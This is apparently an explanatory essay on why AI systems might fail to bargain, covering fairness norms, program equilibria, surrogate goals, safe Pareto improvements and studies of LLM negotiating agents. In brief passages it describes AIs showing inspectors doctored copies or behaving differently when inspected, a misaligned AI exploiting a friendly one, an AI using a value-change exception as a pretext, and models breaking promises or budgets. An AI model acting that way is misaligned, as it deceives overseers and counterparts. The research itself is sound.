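Patience solves only part of the problem. It may stop an AI from making a foolish commitment that it would have avoided after a little more thought, but the 60/40 game has no time pressure. A and B can think for as long as they like and still clash if each chooses without knowing what the other will do. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about "updateless" agents, which never need to commit in advance because they always act as they would have wished to commit before learning what they now know. If two such agents disregard each other's demands, they face the same problem.

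### Four ideas of a fair agreement

An even split is a natural meeting point when both parties are in the same position, but when they are not, sincere attempts at fairness can also clash. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a variant of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, A gets 4 and B gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. They can also agree to toss a coin between the two concerts, which gives A 3 and B 1.5 on average.

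Four well-known principles for choosing among agreements recommend three different outcomes. In all four, a party's gain is what it gets above its disagreement point, which is zero here.

| Bargaining solution | What it selects | Result in this game |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The largest total gain | Bach, (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | The largest gain for whoever gains least | Stravinsky, (2, 2) |
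| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | A coin toss, (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain | A coin toss, (3, 1.5) |

Bach gives the larger total gain, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky gives the worse-off party 2 instead of 1. The product of the two parties' gains is 4 for either concert and 4.5 for the coin toss. The toss also gives each party, on average, 75% of its maximum gain, which is 4 for A and 2 for B.

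None of these is clearly the right answer. The utilitarian and egalitarian solutions require a way to compare A's gains with B's, and the result may depend on the units. If B's payoffs were ten times as large, (4, 10) for Bach and (2, 20) for Stravinsky, the utilitarian solution would switch to Stravinsky, which would have the larger total, and the egalitarian solution would switch to Bach, which would give more to whoever gained less. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would still select a coin toss, because they don't depend on the units used to measure each party's gains.

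The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can also give different splits. Suppose A and B divide 100, both start from zero, and A has no use for more than 60. The Nash solution is still 50–50, because ruling out agreements it would not have selected doesn't change it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could get, which is 60 for A and 100 for B, so A gets 37.5 and B gets 62.5. One defence of it is that no party ends up worse off when new opportunities make larger gains possible, which the Nash solution doesn't guarantee.

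Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that have each resolved to punish bullies. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash solution is bullying, and the other thinks the same of demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the example with the limit of 60, A would insist on 50 and B on 62.5. Each would consider itself reasonable and the other a bully, and they would go to war over a difference of 12.5.

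In the original fight over 100, by contrast, the parties would have little to disagree about. A 60–40 split gives each a gain of 10 over fighting, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all select it. The utilitarian solution favors no split over another, because every split adds up to 100. Stastny and colleagues also note that some positions are unreasonable on any impartial view. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), B could not justify insisting on the second as fair. Normative disagreement, meaning disagreement about which principle of fairness should be used to choose among mutually beneficial agreements, therefore requires some asymmetry between the parties, and most real negotiations have plenty of it.

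Self-interest can make the disagreement worse, since A would naturally favour the principle that recommends Bach and B the one that recommends Stravinsky. But A and B can also miss each other when both are generous. If A follows the egalitarian principle and B the utilitarian one, each chooses the other's favourite concert.

### Training agents on different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when developers train AI agents separately and the agents meet only afterwards. They used two learning methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent takes account of how its behaviour will influence what the other learns. The second method, a version of tit-for-tat, trains one policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and another that punishes the opponent. The agent follows the first policy until it detects cheating, then switches to the second. Some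 of these agents used the utilitarian measure, and others used one that also subtracts a penalty for inequality.

The agents played four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game have only one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Each player earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but the red player loses 2 points when the blue player takes a red coin, and vice versa, so both do best if each takes only coins of its own colour. The other two games were a repeated version of the concert game and a modified Coin Game. In the modified game, the players can collect some coins only together, and one player benefits more from these. Other coins let the player who benefits less catch up.

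When a game had only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate training runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same norm and sharply when they followed different ones. Even LOLA agents, which nobody had given a norm, failed to coordinate in the concert game when their training runs had settled on different concerts.

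The clearest figures come from the tit-for-tat agents in the modified Coin Game. Stastny and colleagues used a score on which 0 means a complete breakdown and 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two norms. Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two inequality-averse agents scored 0.95, but a utilitarian first player and an inequality-averse second player scored only 0.12, because the agents mistook attempts to follow another norm for cheating and punished them. Different norms do not always lead to a clash, however. With the roles reversed, the score was 0.92, presumably because neither player then claimed more than the other would allow.

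"Norm-adaptive" agents can follow more than one norm. The version in these experiments starts with one norm from a list. If the other player seems to be following a different norm on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the listed norms. In the pairing that scored 0.12, making only the second player adaptive raised the score to 0.69. Making only the first player adaptive, or both players, raised it to 0.91. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no norm in common.

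These are early results with small learning agents in very simple worlds. The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, and the researchers supplied the list of norms and the procedure for switching between them. They also discarded some training runs, including those in which agents using the utilitarian measure learned the egalitarian outcome instead. Different norms caused little extra failure among LOLA agents in the modified Coin Game, because nearly all of them had learned something close to the egalitarian outcome. The experiments show that agents can cooperate well with their training partners and fail with equally cooperative strangers, but they don't show how often more advanced systems would fail in this way.

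### The price of flexibility

A stubborn agent can exploit an adaptive one. If A insists on Bach and B will accept either concert, A gets 4 and B gets 1, so A has good reason to keep insisting. If B also insisted on its own preference, both would get 0, so flexibility still helps B in this encounter. But a reputation for flexibility could hurt B in later ones.

Stastny and colleagues prove that no strategy fully escapes this tradeoff. Suppose A follows the utilitarian norm and B the egalitarian one, and that B can't gain by departing from A's norm, nor A by departing from B's. B can then get at most 1 against A's strategy, and A can get at most 2 against B's. The best they can reach together is (2, 1), for example by attending Bach in a third of the rounds, attending Stravinsky in another third, and failing to meet in the rest. This is better than never meeting, but A would do better at (4,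 1) and B at (2, 2). To do better than (2, 1), at least one of them has to use a strategy that the other could exploit.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky makes a similar proposal, which is to accept an unfair deal only if the other party also does worse than it would under the deal one considers fair. Suppose A and B get (8, 8) if they fail to agree. A thinks (12, 12) is fair, and B thinks (11, 13) is. If A accepted (11, 13), it would reward B for its self-serving idea of fairness. But A can safely accept (10, 11), because B's idea of fairness then leaves B with one point less than it would get under (12, 12). B can accept it too, because A gets one point less than it would under (11, 13). Both do better than they would without a deal.

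One reader suggested giving each party what the *other* considers its fair share. That leads to (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). (In the concert game, it leads to the (2, 1) that Stastny and colleagues derived.) Other readers objected that B would then lose nothing by exaggerating its claims, since B's payoff would depend only on A's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky's rule wastes some of the prize so that exaggerating lowers a party's payoff.

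Even so, a party may refuse to use the procedure. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that doesn't mind conflict very much and is confident that a friendly AI will back down without the procedure. Clippy opts out because it expects the friendly AI to demand more if it knew that a clash would end in a mild compromise. The friendly AI could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had refused, which may be harder to verify than an ordinary promise.

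### Later tests with language models

Language models have had mixed success in games like Bach or Stravinsky. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents based on Llama 3.1 405B were still largely uncoordinated after repeated play, while those based on Claude 3.5 came close to perfect coordination. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that GPT-4o agents coordinated less well in this game when they could communicate. When *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired different models, the outcome they settled on depended on which player role each model had. The favoured option was also the first on the list, so the models may have coordinated only by following the order of the labels. An arbitrary convention like this works well only if both systems have learned the same one.

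*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested moral principles more directly. Two agents based on open-weight models debated for three rounds over how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One had documents on an ethical framework such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, and the other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain demographic groups. The principled agent moderated the biased one's position without fully changing it, and the negotiated result was sometimes fairer than what either would have chosen alone. But the experiment did not pair two principled agents, and its agents had nothing to lose by holding out, whereas in the concert game both get nothing if they disagree.

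## Would more capable AI systems bargain better?

Two parties may fight because one cannot prove what it knows, or because neither can trust the other to keep a promise. More capable AI systems might overcome both problems. Unlike a person, an AI system is software, so it could give a rival a copy of itself. Clifton suggests that AGIs could let rivals inspect such copies until the rivals understood which commitments the AGIs had made. AGIs could also commit to a treaty through a "value handshake", in which they build a successor whose goal is to carry out the treaty.

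A more general reason for optimism is that good bargaining takes foresight and an accurate picture of the other side, and both should improve as AI systems become more capable. A fight destroys things that both sides want, so a system that is good at getting what it wants should also be good at finding alternatives to fighting. But greater capability would help a system to bluff as well as to see through bluffs, and it is unclear which ability would improve faster. Even highly skilled systems could also fail in the 60/40 game, since A and B can each reason flawlessly from what they believe and still lock in a demand for 60.

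### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares AI systems to companies that want to work together. If the companies trade, they have to negotiate, enforce contracts and miss some deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have more trouble keeping managers and staff in line. Two AIs could avoid that problem too by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their goals, checking its design during construction, and transferring everything they own to it. Dai thinks checking a new system as it is built would be much easier than proving what code an existing one is running. If so, a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

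A merger would solve the enforcement problem, but the parties would still have to agree on the weights. If A and B value every unit of the prize equally, even a slightly larger weight on A's goal would make the new AI give A all 100, so they would have to agree on a division or a lottery instead. Merging also requires goals that the parties can write down and average, but today's language models have no explicit formula for what they value.

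In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai points out that easy coordination among AIs might not help people. AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that future machines would rely on such laws, and that the same laws would protect human property. An AI that lets humans shut it down or change it might also be unable to merge with one that doesn't, which would put the more controllable AI at a disadvantage.

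### Programs that read each other

AI systems that don't merge could still make promises that depend on each other's code. Suppose A and B must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets 50. If both arm, each gets 40. If only one arms, it gets 70 and the other gets 10. Whatever the other does, each does better by arming, so both arm and get 40. A simple promise doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because if A bound itself to stay unarmed, B would arm and get 70.

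In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed letting computer programs make the choice after reading each other's source code. A and B could each submit a program that stays unarmed if the other program is identical to it and arms otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 50. If A submits anything else, B's program arms, and A can get at most 40. Neither player gains by switching programs, so the two programs form what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium.

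The two programs must match character for character, so an extra space in B's code would make both sides arm. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria very brittle. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposes a less brittle program. With a small probability, say 5%, it stays unarmed without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program's play against its own and does the same. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that ends, after 20 steps on average, when one of them stays unarmed without looking. Each earlier step copies that choice, so both stay unarmed. Against a program that always arms, Oesterheld's program arms 95% of the time. It resembles tit-for-tat but works in a game that the parties play only once.

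Real AI systems are much harder to read than these programs. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that a neural network stores its strategy in millions of numbers that another agent can't interpret, and that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. To get around this, they had language models write strategies as ordinary code and revise them after reading the other side's code. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a foraging task on a grid. It would help A and B only if each could be sure that the code it read was the code the other would follow.

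### What conditional commitments can achieve

Promises that depend on other promises can be circular. If A promises to do whatever B does, and B promises to do the opposite of whatever A does, they cannot both keep their word. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this by fixing a list of possible commitments in advance, so that every pair leads to a definite result. It proves that two players with the right list can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone. Each player can still choose to play the original game without a commitment.

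The theorem assumes binding commitments, no private information and, for some outcomes, a way to draw lots together. In the 60/40 game, A and B can each secure 40 by demanding 40, so the theorem covers every split from 40–60 to 60–40. It also covers wasteful outcomes, such as splitting the prize evenly nine times out of ten and destroying it the tenth time, for an average of 45 each.

So conditional commitments make peace possible, but they don't determine which peaceful outcome the parties will choose, and parties who misjudge each other can still commit to incompatible demands. The result may also be bad for outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. These promises can keep prices as high as a monopolist would set them, because no shop gains customers by cutting its prices.

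### Revealing a secret in return for a promise

Conditional commitments can also help when one party has private information. In the earlier example, where A makes one final offer, A risks war with a strong B by offering only 10. If a strong B could prove its strength, A would offer 50 and there would be no war. Parties that can prove their strength often do, because the other side would take silence as a sign of weakness.

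*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case in which a strong B would still not reveal its strength. B has a weak point in one of two places, and any inspectors who confirmed its strength would also learn which one. Suppose that if A makes a surprise strike on the right place, A gains 15 and B loses 15, but if A strikes the wrong place, A loses 20. A won't strike blindly, because it would lose 2.5 on average. Once the inspectors have reported, A can offer 50 and then strike the right place, which leaves B with 35. A strong B can get 50 by fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out.

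B could instead commit to letting the inspectors in only if A has committed to sparing the weak point and offering 55 to a strong B. A then gets 45 against a strong B, compared with 30 from a war, and can still keep 90 against a weak one. If A makes no such commitment, B keeps the inspectors out and A learns nothing.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that commitments of this kind can support every efficient outcome that gives each party at least what it could secure alone, given what it knows. They make the strong assumption that a party can withhold its secret but cannot lie about it, so, unlike Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller, the parties need no incentive to be honest. The theorem also assumes that the parties start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is, choose their commitments at the same time, and can make those commitments respond to each other.

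### Surrogate goals

All these results concern efficient agreements that the parties *could* reach, but a safe Pareto improvement is meant to help even if they fail to reach one. It is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were, so they do not have to agree on what is fair or on what would otherwise have happened. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies people who send representatives to play a game for them. Before the game begins, the people jointly change the representatives' instructions, either by ruling out some options or by telling the representatives to value the outcomes differently.

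A surrogate goal is one such instruction. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob tells the AI agent that handles such decisions for him to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. If Bob's agent gives in 70% of the time, Alice still gets her way that often and still loses $100 the rest of the time, but Bob no longer suffers any bad publicity.

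Bob could also have told his agent never to give in to threats, but that would leave Alice worse off, and she might not believe the agent would hold firm. A surrogate goal doesn't change her chances. Bob doesn't need to work out how strong her position is, as he would if he wanted to buy her off, but he does need to convince her that his agent really cares about burnt money and give her some reason to switch threats. DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk), suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, which would compensate Alice for the risk that the agent is only pretending.

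Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of this kind, using 101 threat scenarios and models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Explaining the goal to the model worked poorly. A procedure with three prompts worked much better. The first prompt detects a threat to burn money, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third asks for a response without mentioning surrogate goals. Training a model on examples worked about as well but had more side effects. In scenarios where money might burn without anyone making a threat, trained models changed their behaviour by roughly 9 percentage points, compared with at most 5 for the three-prompt procedure.

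These experiments show that developers can get a model to respond to both threats in the same way. They don't show that Alice would believe the model would do this, because no opponent in the experiments chose which threat to make. The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. If Bob's agent could answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, the matching response to burnt money would be less obvious.

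### Renegotiating after a clash

Instead of deflecting threats, A and B could agree on what to do if their demands clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, propose "renegotiation programs", which work as follows:

1. Check whether the other party has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, bargain as originally planned.
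2. If so, work out what would happen if both parties bargained as planned.
3. If the result would be wasteful, compare the improvements that each party would accept. If they match, adopt the improvement; otherwise, go ahead with the original result.

DiGiovanni's agenda describes two AIs bargaining over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share, and B demands 80% and threatens to trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. If both use renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then tries to take over without using the device. They could go further by accepting the result of a simulated war. In the fight over 100, this would be a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of the prize and spared both sides the losses from fighting. The agenda cites single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a rough precedent.

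The parties still have to choose among possible improvements. After a clash between two demands of 60, A might propose a 55–45 split and B a 45–55 split, leaving them still in disagreement. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a set of outcomes. A offers every outcome in which B gets 40 and A gets between 40 and 60. B offers every outcome in which A gets 40 and B gets between 40 and 60. The only outcome in both sets is 40 each, so that becomes the fallback. A can accept it without rewarding B for its stubbornness, because B would also have got 40 by accepting A's demand.

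The theorem is that self-interested parties will be willing to use programs that guarantee each of them at least the least it would get in any efficient outcome. It assumes that the parties submit their programs independently and can read each other's programs exactly. Each party must also be certain that the other won't treat it worse for being open to renegotiation, and must choose to renegotiate when doing so can't leave it worse off.

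### How a fallback can raise demands

With a fallback of 40 each, the 60/40 game changes in only one place:

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | 50 each | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| A demands 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | 40 each, instead of nothing |

If A and B kept demanding 60 one time in five, the fallback would raise their average payoffs from 48 to 49.6. But the fallback also leaves them little reason to demand only 40. If B demands 40, A gets 60 by demanding 60 and only 50 by demanding 40. If B demands 60, A gets 40 either way. Demanding 60 is therefore never worse for A, and it is better if there is any chance that B will demand 40. The same is true for B. If both demand 60, they get 40 each and waste 20.

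That is much better than a clash that destroys everything, but worse than the 48 each they could have averaged without the fallback. As in the earlier case where a clash left each side with 30, making a clash less damaging has encouraged higher demands. Economists call this moral hazard, and it also explains why insured people may take less care of their property.

The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might prevent it. Under "participation independence", A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part in the fallback, so B has no reason to fear that taking part will make A more aggressive. Under "foreknowledge independence", A makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that B wouldn't take part.

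Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will demand 60. Without a fallback, demanding 60 is worth 42 to A on average and demanding 40 is worth 47, so A would demand 40. If A expects the fallback to apply, demanding 60 is worth 54, so A commits to demanding 60. A satisfies participation independence because it makes the same demand whether or not B accepts the fallback. But if B has rejected the fallback and demanded 60, both get nothing. If A had also satisfied foreknowledge independence, it would still have demanded 40.

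If both parties met the stricter condition, the fallback could only help. However, A would have to ignore something it knows and could benefit from, and B may be unable to check that A has done so. Surrogate goals may avoid this problem if A's developers give it one before letting it decide what to demand. A clash would then hurt A's surrogate goal as much as it would have hurt the original one, so A would have no reason to demand more. But if the developers set the demand themselves, knowing that a clash would do them little harm, they might well ask for more. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers it an open question whether the stricter condition is necessary.

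The Center also has doubts about the 2024 theorem. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that B won't bargain harder against parties that offer a fallback, because A could withdraw the offer if B did. But B might not look at A's program in that much detail, and might be tougher on anyone who uses safe Pareto improvements at all. The published version of the program also makes its offer unconditionally, so B has little to lose by pushing for more. The agenda suggests making the offer conditional, which appears straightforward, but the Center still has to confirm that it works.

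### Improving every outcome in proportion

The fallback raises demands because it makes a clash less bad without changing the other outcomes. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for changes that preserve the balance between risk and reward. In their version of Chicken, two players get −9 each if both dare and 3 each if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never choose this, because swerving is always better for it. But conceding produces the largest total, which the players can use to improve the other outcomes.

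They first play with tokens marked "dare" and "swerve", and bind themselves to act on the result. If the first player's token reads "dare" and the second's reads "swerve", the second player concedes and the first pays it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both tokens read "dare", they draw lots and face the real crash only 5 times in 12; otherwise both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5:

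| Tokens | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both "dare" | −9 each | −2 each |
| One "dare", one "swerve" | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both "swerve" | 3 each | 4 each |

The change makes no outcome worse for either player. Because the same formula applies to every payoff, a player who would have dared in the original game has just as much reason to dare now. Both players can accept the change even if they disagree about what would have happened without it.

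This trick fails in the 60/40 game. Three of its four outcomes already divide all 100, so neither party can gain in those unless the other loses. The formula must therefore leave payoffs of 40, 50 and 60 unchanged. The only formula that does this also leaves every other payoff unchanged, including the zero that each party gets after a clash.

An outside investor can make both players better off. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players sell a security whose value depends on their tokens. In the 60/40 game, A and B could promise an investor the whole prize if both tokens demanded 60, a clash that would otherwise destroy it. An investor who thought this had a 4% chance of happening would pay up to 4 in advance, which A and B could split for 2 each. Their payoffs would otherwise be the same as before, so neither would have a new reason to demand more.

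Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that such sales make safe Pareto improvements possible in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed. In randomly generated games, the new methods, especially payments between players, made improvements available much more often than earlier methods did. But real disputes may not resemble random games. And if A and B were the most powerful actors in the world, they might not find an investor rich enough to pay them and strong enough to collect.

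### What could get in the way

All these devices depend on each party knowing what the other is running. A could show B a doctored copy of itself, or show a genuine one while a different version controlled its weapons. A genuine copy might also realise it was being inspected and behave differently. A trusted third party could host both systems, or the parties could jointly build a new system at a site they both monitor, as in Dai's merger. But most of the theory assumes that inspection is accurate, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave weaker assumptions to later work. Very capable AIs might find new ways to solve this problem, but they might also find new ways to cheat.

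Clifton worries most about an early period in which several AI systems are becoming powerful. If it takes a long time to build a successor that rivals can inspect, a system that tries may fall behind one that doesn't. AI systems might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can redesign themselves or understand one another. Early AGIs might then be little better than people at sharing information and keeping promises, but they could do far more damage.

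Some limits may remain however capable AI systems become. Clifton suggests that a vast AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that others could discover it only by running computationally demanding simulations. Finding a remedy can also take a lot of computation. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show that for some kinds of commitments that the parties can verify afterwards, even deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case.

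A partial improvement in parties' ability to commit could make matters worse. Suppose A threatens to destroy something worth 30 to B unless B hands over 20. If B thinks A is 50% likely to go through with it, B expects to lose 15 by refusing, so it refuses and A gains nothing. If better commitment technology raises the figure to 90%, B expects to lose 27 by refusing and would rather hand over the 20. More parties would then make threats, and some of those threats would be carried out when the targets refused anyway.

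Safe Pareto improvements could reduce the harm from such threats, but only if nobody has ruled them out beforehand. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use them by default, but thinks they deserve work now because early AI systems or their developers might make hasty commitments that their successors cannot undo. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even with plenty of background material, and it plans to test whether they recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. This evidence is informal, and better models may not have the same weakness. But better reasoning would come too late if a system had already locked in its demands.

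Even a sensible safety rule could have this effect. In one of the agenda's examples, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human. It describes the added risk as minimal, though developers would have to ensure that an AI could not use the exception as a pretext for other changes to its values.

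## How well do today's AI systems bargain?

Treaties written in code and mergers between AI systems still exist only in theory and small experiments. Today's agents bargain much as people do, by exchanging messages, usually on behalf of someone who wants to buy or sell something.

Some economists think that even this could transform markets. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient result whoever held the legal rights at the start. In practice, finding a partner, haggling and enforcing the agreement take time and money, so many worthwhile deals never happen. Shahidi and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI agents could bring about a "Coasean singularity". *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a dramatic fall in such costs, which would let self-interested agents make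 efficient, tailor-made agreements.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to take the idea seriously. Businesses don't list every possible version of a product on their websites, and few customers will phone ten businesses to ask. An agent could ask ten businesses' agents with almost no effort.

### Markets run by agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee had a $100 budget, and the agents then bargained on Slack without asking for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Still, participants mostly thought the deals were fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

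The agents left most of the 500 or more listed items unsold. That is a loss only if somebody would have paid a price the owner would have accepted. This is easier to establish in a simulation, where the researchers decide what everyone wants. Bansal and colleagues simulated customers looking for Mexican restaurants and contractors, with agents on both sides. With ideal search, leading models came close to the largest total benefit the market could produce, but their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also favoured the first proposal they received. This gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality, so a restaurant in such a market would have more reason to invest in quick replies than in better food.

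Many negotiations between AI agents end without a deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran about 120,000 negotiations between those agents, all of which used the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated either the price of a chair or several terms of a lease or job offer at once. Judging by the number of observations in the paper's regressions, 68% of the price negotiations and 69% of the others ended in a deal. Some of the failures were caused by the prompts, one of which told the agent to be "the worst negotiator possible".

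When the agents had several issues to settle, nearly all their deals had about the same total value, around 4,300 points, so good results depended on whether the agents agreed at all. Vaccaro and colleagues scored each prompt for warmth and dominance. Their estimates imply that the warmest possible agent would earn about 60 points less per deal than the coldest, out of roughly 1,800, but about 260 points more per negotiation because it would reach a deal more often. Dominant agents got more out of each deal but did not earn significantly more overall. They faced the same tradeoff as A did when it made one final offer to a B of unknown strength.

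### Who gains from a stronger model?

Anthropic also ran three simulated markets alongside the real one. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented its owner and $38 when Haiku did.

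The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair as the others did, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the trades Haiku had made for them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. This finding does not really contradict the competition's results, since everyone there used the same model and had days to refine their prompts.

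Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar gap in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with sales in which DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, sellers with a weaker model got prices 9.5% lower on average, and buyers with a weaker model paid about 2% more. The sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage than their prices, because the goods cost them the same either way.

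Weaker models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for the stronger models. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the list price.

Zhu and colleagues deliberately set some buyers' budgets below what the item had cost the seller. In those cases no sale could benefit both sides, and a good agent would have walked away. A high agreement rate can therefore indicate bad bargaining. GPT-3.5 closed more deals than average at every budget level but made the least total profit of any seller.

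In these sales, a stronger model helps its user largely at the other side's expense, so the price may not change if buyer and seller both upgrade. Better models can also find deals that weaker ones miss. In Anthropic's mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku, though some of those deals may have replaced ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

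### Trading chips across a board

Haggling over a price mostly moves money from one side to the other. Wyse and colleagues built CT-Bench, a board game in which two AI agents can both gain by working together but also have a reason to break their promises.

Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Stepping onto a red square uses up a red chip, and stepping onto a blue square uses up a blue one. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue chips, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip left over, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. If both take the shortest route, they score 140 between them.

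There are 80 boards of three types:

- On 20 **independent** boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips.
- On 20 **mutually dependent** boards, neither can, and each needs exactly two chips from the other.
- On 40 **asymmetric** boards, Red can get there alone but Blue needs at least one of Red's chips.

On an asymmetric board, the disagreement point (what each player scores without a deal) is 70 for Red and 0 for Blue. Red gains nothing by helping Blue for free. But if Red pays for one of Blue's steps and, in return, takes a route on which Blue pays for two of Red's, Red ends up with 75 and Blue with 65, so both do better.

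In the main version of the game, such a deal requires trust because the players cannot hand over chips in advance. They can only promise to spend chips on some of each other's later steps, and nothing forces them to keep the promise. Once Blue has crossed the squares where it needed help, it has no reason to spend chips on Red's steps. The same commitment problem arises when B promises not to reopen a deal after B has become stronger.

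Six language models each played against a copy of themselves. Without contracts, they achieved 77% of the best joint score on average, and players failed to make 32% of the payments they promised, including cases in which they had run out of the right chips. The failure rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-4.1 and 94% for Qwen-3-30B. On the asymmetric boards, no model found a deal that left both players better off than they would have been alone.

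Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. They tried three kinds:

- A **code contract** lists the squares on which one player will pay for the other. The game makes the payments automatically, and a player who cannot pay scores zero.
- A **plain-language contract** is simply the players' conversation. Another language model rereads it every turn and decides whether it covers the next move.
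- A **points contract** promises the other player a share of the 20 points for reaching the goal. The game transfers the points at the end.

| | Share of best joint score | Both reach the goal | Promised payments outside the contract not made | Both beat their solo score (asymmetric boards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 32% | 0% |
| Code contract | 89% | 79% | 29% | 6% |
| Plain-language contract | 75% | 57% | 33% | 9% |
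| Points contract | 78% | 62% | 30% | 10% |

The code contract helped most where models had done badly. Qwen-3-30B rose from 52% to 82% of the best joint score, and Qwen-3-235B from 66% to 90%, while the two Llama models barely changed. Five of the six models played each board only once under each condition, so small differences in the table mean little.

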